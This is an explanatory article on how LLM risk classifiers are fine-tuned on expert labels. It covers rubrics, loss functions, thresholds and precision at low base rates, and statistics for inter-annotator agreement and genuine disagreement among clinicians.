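# Expert labels for training LLM risk classifiers: annotation quality, disagreement and fine-tuning

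## How a risk classifier learns from expert labels

A risk classifier is a model that assigns a risk category or harm level to a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers alongside the main language model to detect, for example, harmful medical advice or a user at risk of suicide. Many risk classifiers are also language models. Developers fine-tune them by taking a model that can already process ordinary text and training it further on examples paired with the desired answer, called the label. A lay reader may miss medical, psychiatric or legal dangers, so developers have people with professional training write the labels or at least check them. The classifier's performance then depends on how good these experts' judgements are and on what the developer does when two of them disagree.

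A classifier can filter a prompt before the main model answers it, block a reply before the user reads it, or escalate a conversation by bringing in a human or pointing the user to one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks both prompts and replies, and was trained on 1.19 million labelled examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety models. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further step for adults who opt in. Automated monitoring flags talk of self-harm that points to a serious safety concern, and a small team of trained reviewers reads the case. A friend or relative whom the user named in advance receives a message only if the reviewers share the concern. The human review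 makes sense because a needless message to a user's mother would do much more harm than a needless banner.

Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026, *Beyond the Flag*).

### From rubric to retraining

A user might write that her blood thinner gives her bruises, and a chatbot might reply that she could stop taking the tablets for a few weeks to see whether the bruising clears. The reply is polite and contains no alarming words, but a physician would see a risk of stroke. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar, real example from its dataset, a request for the steps of a "nutrient enema" using parenteral nutrition solutions. The request looks like a nursing question unless the reader knows that these solutions go into a vein.

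A company that wants to catch the blood-thinner reply starts with a rubric, the written definitions and examples that tell annotators which label to give. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of chatbots whose users say they intend to treat themselves, has a rubric close to what the company needs. A reply is "safe" if it only refuses, explains the risks, refers the user to a professional or gives other information that does not materially help the plan. It is "leaky" if it discloses relevant facts about the medicine but does not recommend a treatment or supply a regimen. A third label covers replies that go further. The wording does not make clear whether "leave the tablets off" counts as recommending a treatment, so a company that borrowed the rubric would need to add a sentence about stopping a medicine. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes how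 OpenAI built its moderation classifier, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own subjective judgement, which produced inconsistent labels that confused the model. They met regularly to discuss borderline cases and used the results to revise the instructions.

Next the company chooses cases to label. Random sampling wastes expert time because harmful material is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. They therefore mixed random samples with texts that received high or uncertain scores from the existing model.

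Experts then label the data. In *TAF-MED*, two physicians each worked through the same 400 conversations, which contained 1,200 replies. They saw the conversations in different orders, and neither knew the other's labels, the chatbots' names or an automated judge's verdicts. This blinding makes it meaningful to compare the two sets of labels, whether by simple percentages or by a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement.

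When experts' labels differ, a further expert can decide between them, which is called adjudication. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used adjudication in an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third clinical psychologist decided the other 11. In *TAF-MED*, the two physicians conferred and made the final decisions themselves. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a cruder rule for its ratings of patient harm and keeps the more severe of the two. Always keeping the more severe rating moves borderline cases to the harmful side, so a classifier trained on the result will flag more of them.

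Once the labels are settled, the developer fine-tunes the model on most of the examples and holds back the rest for testing. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's family of moderation models, used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing. The developer then deploys a classifier that passes, and real traffic reveals cases that the first round of labels did not cover. In the Ash audit of 20,000 sampled conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the live safety classifier had missed, although the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Such missed cases are obvious candidates for the next round of labeling.

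### Fine-tuning and the cross-entropy loss

For each example the model computes a score s for every category. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose the blood-thinner reply gets a score of 1.4 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". The probabilities are then 0.80 and 0.20. The physicians' label is "harmful", and training needs a number for how far off the model is. Nearly all classifiers use the cross-entropy loss:

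L = − Σ_i y_i log p_i

Here y_i is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for every other, so the sum reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled category. For the reply, the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. It would be only 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 4.61 at 0.01, so the loss is far larger when the model confidently contradicts a label than when it is uncertain.

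Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, in small steps that lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_i − y_i. For "harmful", the slope is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80, so the step raises that score. For "safe", it is +0.80, so the step lowers that score. The adjustments shrink as the predicted probabilities get closer to the label. Over thousands of examples, they determine the decision boundary, the region of cases where the verdict switches from safe to harmful.

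The formula is the same whether the label is right or wrong. If a tired physician had marked the reply "safe", training would have moved the model towards classifying it as safe. The formula also works with a soft label, where y spreads the 1 over several categories.

Developers use this loss with two different designs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification layer, a small network on top of the language model that turns its internal representation of the text into one score per category. The model scores a text's safety, 14 categories of harm and 11 types of jailbreak (attempts to trick a chatbot out of its rules) in a single pass, without generating any text.

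The other design generates its verdict as text. The *ShieldGemma* prompt contains the user's message, a safety principle and the question of whether the message violates that principle. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No" and then give reasons. Google fine-tuned the model on that first word alone. In the basic setting, the probability of a violation is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No" gives 0.75. A developer can also train on the reasons. The training examples of *DT-Guard* (2026) contain step-by-step written reasoning, the user's intent, the risk category and the safety label. Cross-entropy then applies to every token of the target, where a token is a word or another fragment of text. The model learns the wording of the reasoning as well as the verdict, so an expert's corrections to a model's reasoning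 can serve as training material.

A classification layer takes much less compute to run than a model that generates text. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, against 7 to 27 billion for the text-generating models in its comparison, and it processed up to 16 times as many texts in the same time. The advantage of generating text is that the model can write out its reasons, which a reviewer can then dispute. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) aims to combine some of both advantages by using one classifier for the verdict and another to mark the words in the prompt that justify it.

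### Threshold, precision, recall and base rate

The system acts when the classifier's probability reaches a threshold, which Zaratiana and colleagues set at 0.5 for harm categories. A company can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI attributed failures to block content mostly to a classifier that underestimated severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

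Two measures describe what a given threshold does:

recall = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases

precision = harmful cases flagged / all cases flagged

A lower threshold catches more harmful cases, which raises recall, but it usually also causes more false alarms, which lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. GLiGuard, a small model, averaged an F1 of 87.7 out of 100 across five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models.

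Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases among those the classifier processes. In the Ash audit, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly drawn conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in 6, a base rate of 1%. An LLM that the auditors used as a judge (not the live classifier) had flagged 11 conversations, including all 6. Its recall was therefore 100%, though with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 54%. It raised false alarms on only 5 of the 594 harmless conversations (0.84%), but because harmful conversations were so rare, those 5 made up nearly half of what it flagged, and its precision was 55% (6/11).

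With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general relation is:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If recall (r) stays at 100% and the false positive rate (f) at 0.84%, precision depends only on the base rate (b). Precision is 99% on a test set that is half harmful, and 55% at the Ash sample's base rate of 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking at 0.05%. At that base rate, the same classifier's precision would be about 6%, or about 17 false alarms for every true one.

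Expert-labeled datasets almost never have the same base rate of risk as real traffic, because it is too expensive to have psychiatrists read thousands of harmless messages. When Krishnan and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, they deliberately added posts at under-represented severity levels. In the resulting dataset, 41% of posts are at the most severe level, and they warn against using it to predict precision in deployment. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, provided that the labeled cases resemble real ones.

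### Who labels, and what a label records

Three kinds of people label the data. A domain professional, such as a psychiatrist or a pharmacist, knows what tends to happen to patients. A policy specialist knows the rubric, its history and its hard cases. The internal auditors who checked outside annotators' work for Markov and colleagues had this role. Domain professionals and policy specialists both count as expert annotators. Crowd workers have no special training and are paid to label, usually in large numbers. Krishnan and colleagues describe a well-known dataset of Reddit users in which clinicians labeled 245 people and crowd workers labeled 621.

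Models also do a growing share of the labelling. For *ExpGuard*, three LLMs labelled the training data, and an example was kept only if at least two chose the same category. Human experts in finance, medicine and law annotated the 2,275 test examples. For *DT-Guard*, a model relabelled public datasets, and experts then confirmed or rejected the corrections that were unanimous across repeated votes. When a classifier is said to rest on expert labels, the experts may therefore have labelled its training data, labelled its test data, or checked a model's labels afterwards.

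The right annotator depends on what the label records, which may be a fact. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, has a judge decide whether the patient's discharge note supports each of the chatbot's claims and quote the note verbatim. If the chatbot says the patient should take her blood thinner twice a day, any careful reader can find the correct label by checking the note.

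A label may instead record whether a text fits a rule. *OneShield* (2025) includes a detector for health advice, which it defines as an explicit recommendation on what a person should do. Both "stop taking the tablets" and "keep taking the tablets" fit this definition. A physician who left advice unflagged because it was good would be labeling it incorrectly. The correct label is the one that follows the rubric, so it can change if the rubric's owner rewrites the rubric.

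A label may instead record a professional judgement. *DischargeBench* has one question for whether a claim conflicts with the patient's record and another for whether it is clinically appropriate, questionable or harmful. In its example, a chatbot tells a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen for pain. The advice is dangerous, but it doesn't conflict with the record because the note doesn't mention ibuprofen. A judgement like this can't be checked against a document. The label is correct if a competent clinician with the relevant details would stand by it, and competent clinicians may disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate chatbot replies on mental health, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, allows for disagreement by collecting three expert ratings for each of 4,249 possible actions, or 12,747 in total.

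A classifier built to apply a content rule can be poor at judging the level of risk. OpenAI's 2023 moderation policy defined self-harm content as a graphic description of self-harm or support for it, and a quiet farewell note contains neither. Krishnan and colleagues tested the company's current moderation service on 516 posts that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels by how strong a response each one called for. The service separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. When it in effect had to assign one of the four levels, its average F1 was only 0.40, and it put far too many posts in the most serious one. A general-purpose LLM prompted with the psychiatrist's own definitions reached 0.56. That is still modest, and the same psychiatrist wrote both the prompt and the labels, with two colleagues checking only 20 posts. At this scale, the models that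 the team fine-tuned on labelled examples did no better than the prompted LLM.

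## Measuring agreement between annotators

After two physicians independently label the same replies, a developer can measure how much they agree. Low agreement can come from a vague rubric or poorly trained annotators, but it can also mean the question is subjective, as James notes in *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures.

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which both annotators chose the same label. It includes agreement that occurs by chance. Two people who each flagged a small share of messages at random would still agree on nearly every message, because both would leave most unflagged.

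### Cohen's kappa and rare harm

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement the two annotators would reach if each flagged messages at random at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 messages, each flags 50 as harmful, and 30 of those flags fall on the same messages. Each has flagged 20 that the other passed, and both have passed 930. Raw agreement is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. By chance, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the messages and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95, so the expected chance agreement, P_e, is 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

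Now suppose each annotator flags 500 messages, 480 of which both flag. They still differ on 40 messages and raw agreement is still 96%, but P_e drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.92.

Researchers often describe kappa using Landis and Koch's scale: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. On this scale, the rare-harm pair is "moderate" and the balanced pair "almost perfect", although both have the same number of disagreements. The cut-offs are conventions, and James cites critics who find them too rigid for subjective tasks. The labels also don't show how uncertain a kappa estimate is. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the rare-harm kappa at roughly 0.45 to 0.71. The interval is this wide even with 1,000 messages because so few of them are harmful.

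### The dispute over base rates

Statisticians call a low kappa alongside high raw agreement the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats it as one. By its account the trouble starts when one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, and it recommends a coefficient called AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet objects to kappa's chance term. In the rare-harm example that term is 0.905, as if the annotators had guessed on every message, while Gwet holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. AC1 keeps the form of the kappa formula but, for two categories, uses

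P_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of messages flagged. This is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as harm gets rarer.

The choice of coefficient can change how reliable clinicians' diagnoses appear. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* examined four pairs of raters who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder and agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, also prefers AC1. Its two psychiatrists agreed in 90.4% of 1,048 cases on whether the notes supported any diagnosis, and the reported percentages imply a kappa of about 0.60 and an AC1 of about 0.87.

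Another alternative, Randolph's kappa, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, whatever the base rates. *CQA-Eval* (2025) uses it to measure agreement among clinical experts who rated answers to medical questions. The table applies each measure to the two examples above and to a third case, in which one annotator flags 50 of the 1,000 messages and the other flags none. The last row gives F1, calculated by treating one annotator's flags as predictions and the other's as the correct labels.

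| Measure | Each flags 5% | Each flags 50% | One flags 5%, the other nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| F1 on the harmful label | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows a serious problem with using AC1 in this field. AC1 is 0.95 even though an annotator who never flags anything is useless for training a risk classifier. A low kappa is the better warning here. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets low kappas in this way. Its LLM evaluators agreed on a high percentage of answers in one category, and the low kappas showed that this was due to the imbalance of the labels. A developer who gets a low kappa also cannot solve the problem by computing AC1 and interpreting it on the Landis and Koch scale.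 *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients are not comparable and that the scale does not apply to AC1.

Kappa's critics are right that it varies with the base rate of harmful messages, even when annotators' skill stays the same. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of harmful messages and 90% of harmless ones correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of messages whatever the base rate, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the messages are harmful and only 0.25 if 5% are. Their labels are also worse at the 5% base rate, because only 32% of each annotator's flags are correct. A low kappa is therefore a good reason to doubt the labels but a poor measure of the annotators' skill. A developer who increases the share of harmful cases in a sample will usually see a higher kappa than the same annotators would reach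 on real traffic. Comparing two annotation teams by kappa would be misleading unless their samples had similar base rates.

### Harm levels, missing labels and scores

Many rubrics have ordered levels of harm, and ordinary kappa counts "harmless" against "severe" as no worse than "moderate" against "severe". Weighted kappa adds a penalty that grows with the gap:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

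Here o_ij is the share of items that the first annotator put at level i and the second at level j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The penalty w_ij is the distance between the levels (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

Suppose two physicians grade 100 replies, and each calls 50 harmless, 25 moderate and 25 severe. They agree on 70, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.52. Kappa with quadratic weights is 0.78 if all 30 disagreements are one level apart, but 0.13 if they are all between harmless and severe. Weighted kappa is the better choice whenever a two-level mistake would do more damage than a one-level one, but the developer should choose the weights before seeing the results.

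Both forms of kappa need two annotators who labelled every item. A company may instead have a dozen pharmacists who each label part of the queue. Krippendorff's alpha suits that case, since it accepts any number of annotators and tolerates gaps:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered categories, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it can be the squared difference. Alpha is also 0.58 in the rare-harm example, so it depends on the base rate as kappa does.

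For numerical scores, such as severity from 0 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_annotators + σ²_error)

The middle term in the denominator accounts for annotators who are stricter or more lenient overall. This version measures absolute agreement, and a second version leaves that term out to measure consistency. If one psychiatrist scores every conversation exactly two points above a colleague, their consistency is a perfect 1 but their absolute agreement is lower. Consistency is enough for ranking conversations, but a classifier that must act at a fixed severity needs absolute agreement.

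Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for both consistency and absolute agreement, because a higher value for consistency reveals systematic bias. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found this pattern in four LLM judges, which ranked chatbots similarly but used the rating scale differently. Medical researchers often interpret ICCs using Koo and Li's bands, listed in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

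### What averaging buys

If single annotators are unreliable, a developer can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k annotators from the reliability R_1 of one:

R_k = k·R_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·R_1)

Averaging the ratings of k annotators preserves the real differences between items and divides the variance of independent errors by k. A single-annotator reliability of 0.269, which is poor, rises to 0.525 when three annotators' ratings are averaged. Eight annotators reach 0.746, so it takes nine to pass 0.75. Each added annotator improves reliability less than the one before, and most budgets would not cover nine psychiatrists per conversation.

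*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the formula on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of ratings, each with 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets had a reliability of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940. Given only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the reliability of averages of every size up to 13. The paper recommends reporting both the single-rater reliability, which describes the labelling process, and the k-rater reliability, which describes the averaged data that people will use. Wong and Paritosh knew of no such formula for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, which many risk classifiers train on.

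The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable and make independent errors, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats the formula's result as an upper bound. Experts who trained together may share a mistaken belief, for example about a drug interaction. Suppose that, of the 0.269 in the example, 0.069 comes from such a shared mistake. The average of nine annotators would still have a measured reliability of 0.77, but only 57% of its variance would reflect real differences in harm. Adding annotators with the same training would not remove the shared mistake.

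### Is expert agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often claim that a model cannot agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) had a version of this claim as its main hypothesis. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen searched for the claim's origin and found six papers that asserted it, none with a source. They also found 20 systems, in six other papers, that had scored above the human agreement on their task. The median agreement for those tasks was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.84.

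The algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose that half of all messages are harmful and that each annotator labels a fraction a of them correctly, with errors that are equally likely in both directions and independent of the other annotator's. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P_o = a² + (1 − a)². Each flags half the messages, so P_e = 0.5, and therefore

κ between two annotators = 2P_o − 1 = (2a − 1)²

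A perfect model agrees with an annotator exactly when the annotator is right. P_o is then a, and

κ between a perfect model and an annotator = 2a − 1

When the annotators' accuracy a is 0.9, they have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, and a perfect model has a kappa of 0.80 with each of them. A model with accuracy m whose errors are also independent has a kappa of (2m − 1)(2a − 1) with each annotator, which exceeds 0.64 as soon as m exceeds 0.9. Under these assumptions, the highest kappa a model can be expected to reach with an annotator is the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other.

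*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses a simulation to test whether a model trained on imperfect labels can become more accurate than the people who wrote them. Two noisy annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On 100 test examples, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The annotators' random errors partly cancelled out in training, and the model learned the underlying pattern.

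The team then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds and hid from the model some of the information the annotators had used. A model with no random noise in its predictions still beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations. The exception had the most consistent annotators, identical thresholds and the most hidden information. A risk classifier could be in that position if the psychiatrists who labelled its data had read the patient's history but the classifier saw only the last message.

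This argument depends largely on the annotators making mistakes independently. If both make the same mistakes on 10% of messages, their kappa with each other is 1, while a perfect model's kappa with each of them is 0.80. A model could then score above 0.80 only by learning their mistakes.

A model that agrees with human raters more than they agree with each other may not be a better rater. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from LLMs, compared model judges with the average of two experts. On one quality, "Endorse", the kappa between the experts was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The judges' kappas with the experts' average were between 0.63 and 0.72 across all three qualities. The paper warns against concluding that the models did better, because an average contains less individual noise than either expert's ratings. A fairer test also holds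 out one human and compares that person's ratings with those of the rest of the panel. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this for summaries of computer code on which raters disagreed. GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than the humans at judging the content, but the held-out humans showed the same apparent advantage.

### Reliable labels can still be wrong

The measures above assess how consistent the labels are (reliability), not whether they capture what the developer cares about (validity). A rubric for flagging every message that contains a number would produce almost perfect agreement but a useless classifier. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by making annotators fall back on superficial rules.

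*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that two groups of annotators can each give reliable ratings and still barely agree with each other. The paper analyzes 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had rated on four qualities under the same instructions. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd workers' had 0.83, both good by the usual standards, but the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04. For the other three qualities, the correlation was no higher than 0.07.

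Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not guessing. Their scores varied with the article but hardly at all with which system had written the summary, whereas the experts' scores did distinguish the systems. An LLM judge agreed moderately with the experts (0.43 to 0.61) and almost not at all with the crowd (0.03 to 0.07). Correcting for unreliable annotators would not have exposed this difference between the panels, because both were reliable.

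Narayanan could not identify the cause, and the result does not prove that the experts were right. The experts also rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 in the second. Discussion may well have corrected real mistakes, but people who see their colleagues' answers also tend to move towards them. A developer who reports agreement after discussion should also report the figure from before it.

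The same check used on summaries can be applied to risk judgements if two panels label the same items. For example, a company could have emergency physicians and pharmacists label the same 200 replies, then compare the two sets of labels before choosing which panel defines harm.

### More items or more annotators per item?

When the number of labels is fixed, collecting more labels per message means labelling fewer messages. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, examines how to divide a fixed number of labels between the number of items (N) and the number of annotators per item (K) so that a test set can reliably distinguish two models. The study uses a simulator built from real ratings, including a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator compares one simulated model that answers like the human raters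 with another that is slightly worse, and records how often a given N and K would detect the difference.

The best way to split ratings between items and raters depends on the metric. For accuracy against the majority label, more items usually helped and more raters per item did not. On the conversation data, the smallest reliable design for this metric used 1,000 ratings, one per item. For a metric that compares the full spread of human answers with the model's, the smallest reliable design used 500 ratings at 80 per item. That covers only about six conversations, which may be enough for a simulator but cannot represent a dozen kinds of harm. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary three to five raters are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the split suits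 the metric.

The 1,000-rating figure also looks too low. The simulator treated each item's ratings as independent of all others, but in practice the same people rate many items, and a rater who is lenient on one tends to be lenient on the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who had given them. Accuracy on the safety conversations then required 5,000 ratings, at 40 per item. On a set of social media comments, where the same raters label a batch of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, still with one rating per comment.

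Other results are mixed on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, found that studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

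These experiments concern test sets, so they do not settle how to label training data. For a test set with hard labels and a few expensive clinicians, the evidence mostly favours labelling many cases once each over labelling fewer cases several times. To calculate agreement, the developer still needs at least two clinicians to label a subset of cases independently. That subset must include enough harmful cases to keep the confidence interval usefully narrow.

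## Telling error from genuine disagreement

Suppose two psychiatrists read the same conversation, and one labels it high risk and the other low risk. One may have clicked the wrong button, or they may disagree about when a chatbot should bring in a human. Kappa is the same in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. A label is an error if its annotator would withdraw it on reflection or if it misapplies the agreed rubric. Correcting it improves the training data. In a genuine disagreement, careful annotators hold different but defensible standards or readings, and a developer who "corrects" one of the labels is choosing between them.

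### Five causes and what would remove them

The table gives five reasons why two experts might label the same text differently.

| Cause | Example | Would retraining the annotators remove it? | Would more context? | Would more annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A tired pharmacist reads 50 mg as 5 mg and passes a dangerous dose | Only partly | No | Mostly, because the others outvote the slip |
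| An unclear rubric | The rubric leaves open whether "leave the tablets off" recommends a treatment | Yes, once someone has rewritten the rubric | No | No |
| Missing context | A reply suggests ibuprofen, and the annotators cannot see whether the user takes a blood thinner | No | Yes | No |
| An ambiguous case | A reply tells a frail patient who often falls to stay on her blood thinner, and the risks of a stroke and a bleed are about equal | No | No | No |
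| Different professional standards | A user hopes she won't wake up tomorrow. One psychiatrist would always bring in a human, and another fears that this would drive her away | Only if one of them gives way | No | No |

When annotators disagree for any reason other than slips, a larger panel measures the split more precisely but does not remove it. Giving annotators extra context helps only if the classifier will receive it too.

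Disagreement caused by ambiguous cases is easy to confuse with disagreement caused by different standards. Annotators are unsure about an ambiguous case and might choose the other label next month, whereas annotators with different standards are each sure of their label and would give it again. Unclear rubrics and different standards also overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that clarifying a vague policy often means deciding whose values it should follow.

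*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives some idea of how much these causes matter in practice. It analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physicians' ratings. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Stable differences between physicians, such as a habit of marking strictly, explained only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Differences between the criteria explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

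Physicians had separately tagged the user's prompt for uncertainty in 8,526 of the cases. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, about the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can agree that a medical question is open, and therefore agree on what a good reply should tell the user. The result suggests that developers would reduce disagreement more by filling gaps in the context than by focusing on difficult medical questions. The gain may be modest, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

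Physicians may still apply different standards, because the 2.4% figure covers only how lenient each physician is in general. Two physicians who are equally strict overall may judge cases involving pregnancy or addiction differently. No physician judged the same case twice, so the 81.8% includes both slips and differences of this kind.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, make the most detailed argument that experts' labels differ for reasons of principle. The team wrote mental-health prompts that varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem, and collected 90 replies from each of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. In a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists went through the rating scales and discussed their differences on practice examples.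 Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them.

The psychiatrists gave 8,640 ratings, scoring eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best): severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. "Boundaries" covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits and when it recommends professional help.

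Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and the two harm factors had 0.161 and 0.186. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the range only to 0.223–0.556. Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four factors and lowest for boundaries, at −0.203.

The team also measured how far the ratings of a reply lay from their average. This distance was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) and for those that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for replies about ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues find this paradoxical because safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real (confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small, at about 0.14 points.

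When psychiatrists A and C differed, A usually gave the higher score. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries factor, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

After the ratings, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked mainly for direct harm and tended to pass a reply that avoided it, even if it did little for the user. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. C stressed that a reply that suits one cultural community may be wrong for another and that the chatbot knows almost nothing about the user's circumstances, so C wanted explicit reminders of the chatbot's limits.

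### Is the divergence principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, so neither more calibration nor adjudication would resolve the disagreement. They argue that the calibration session had already cleared up misunderstandings of the task, and that a longer one might only have produced conformity. They add that adjudication presupposes a correct answer that discussion can uncover, but B thought "there's no blood test for a good response".

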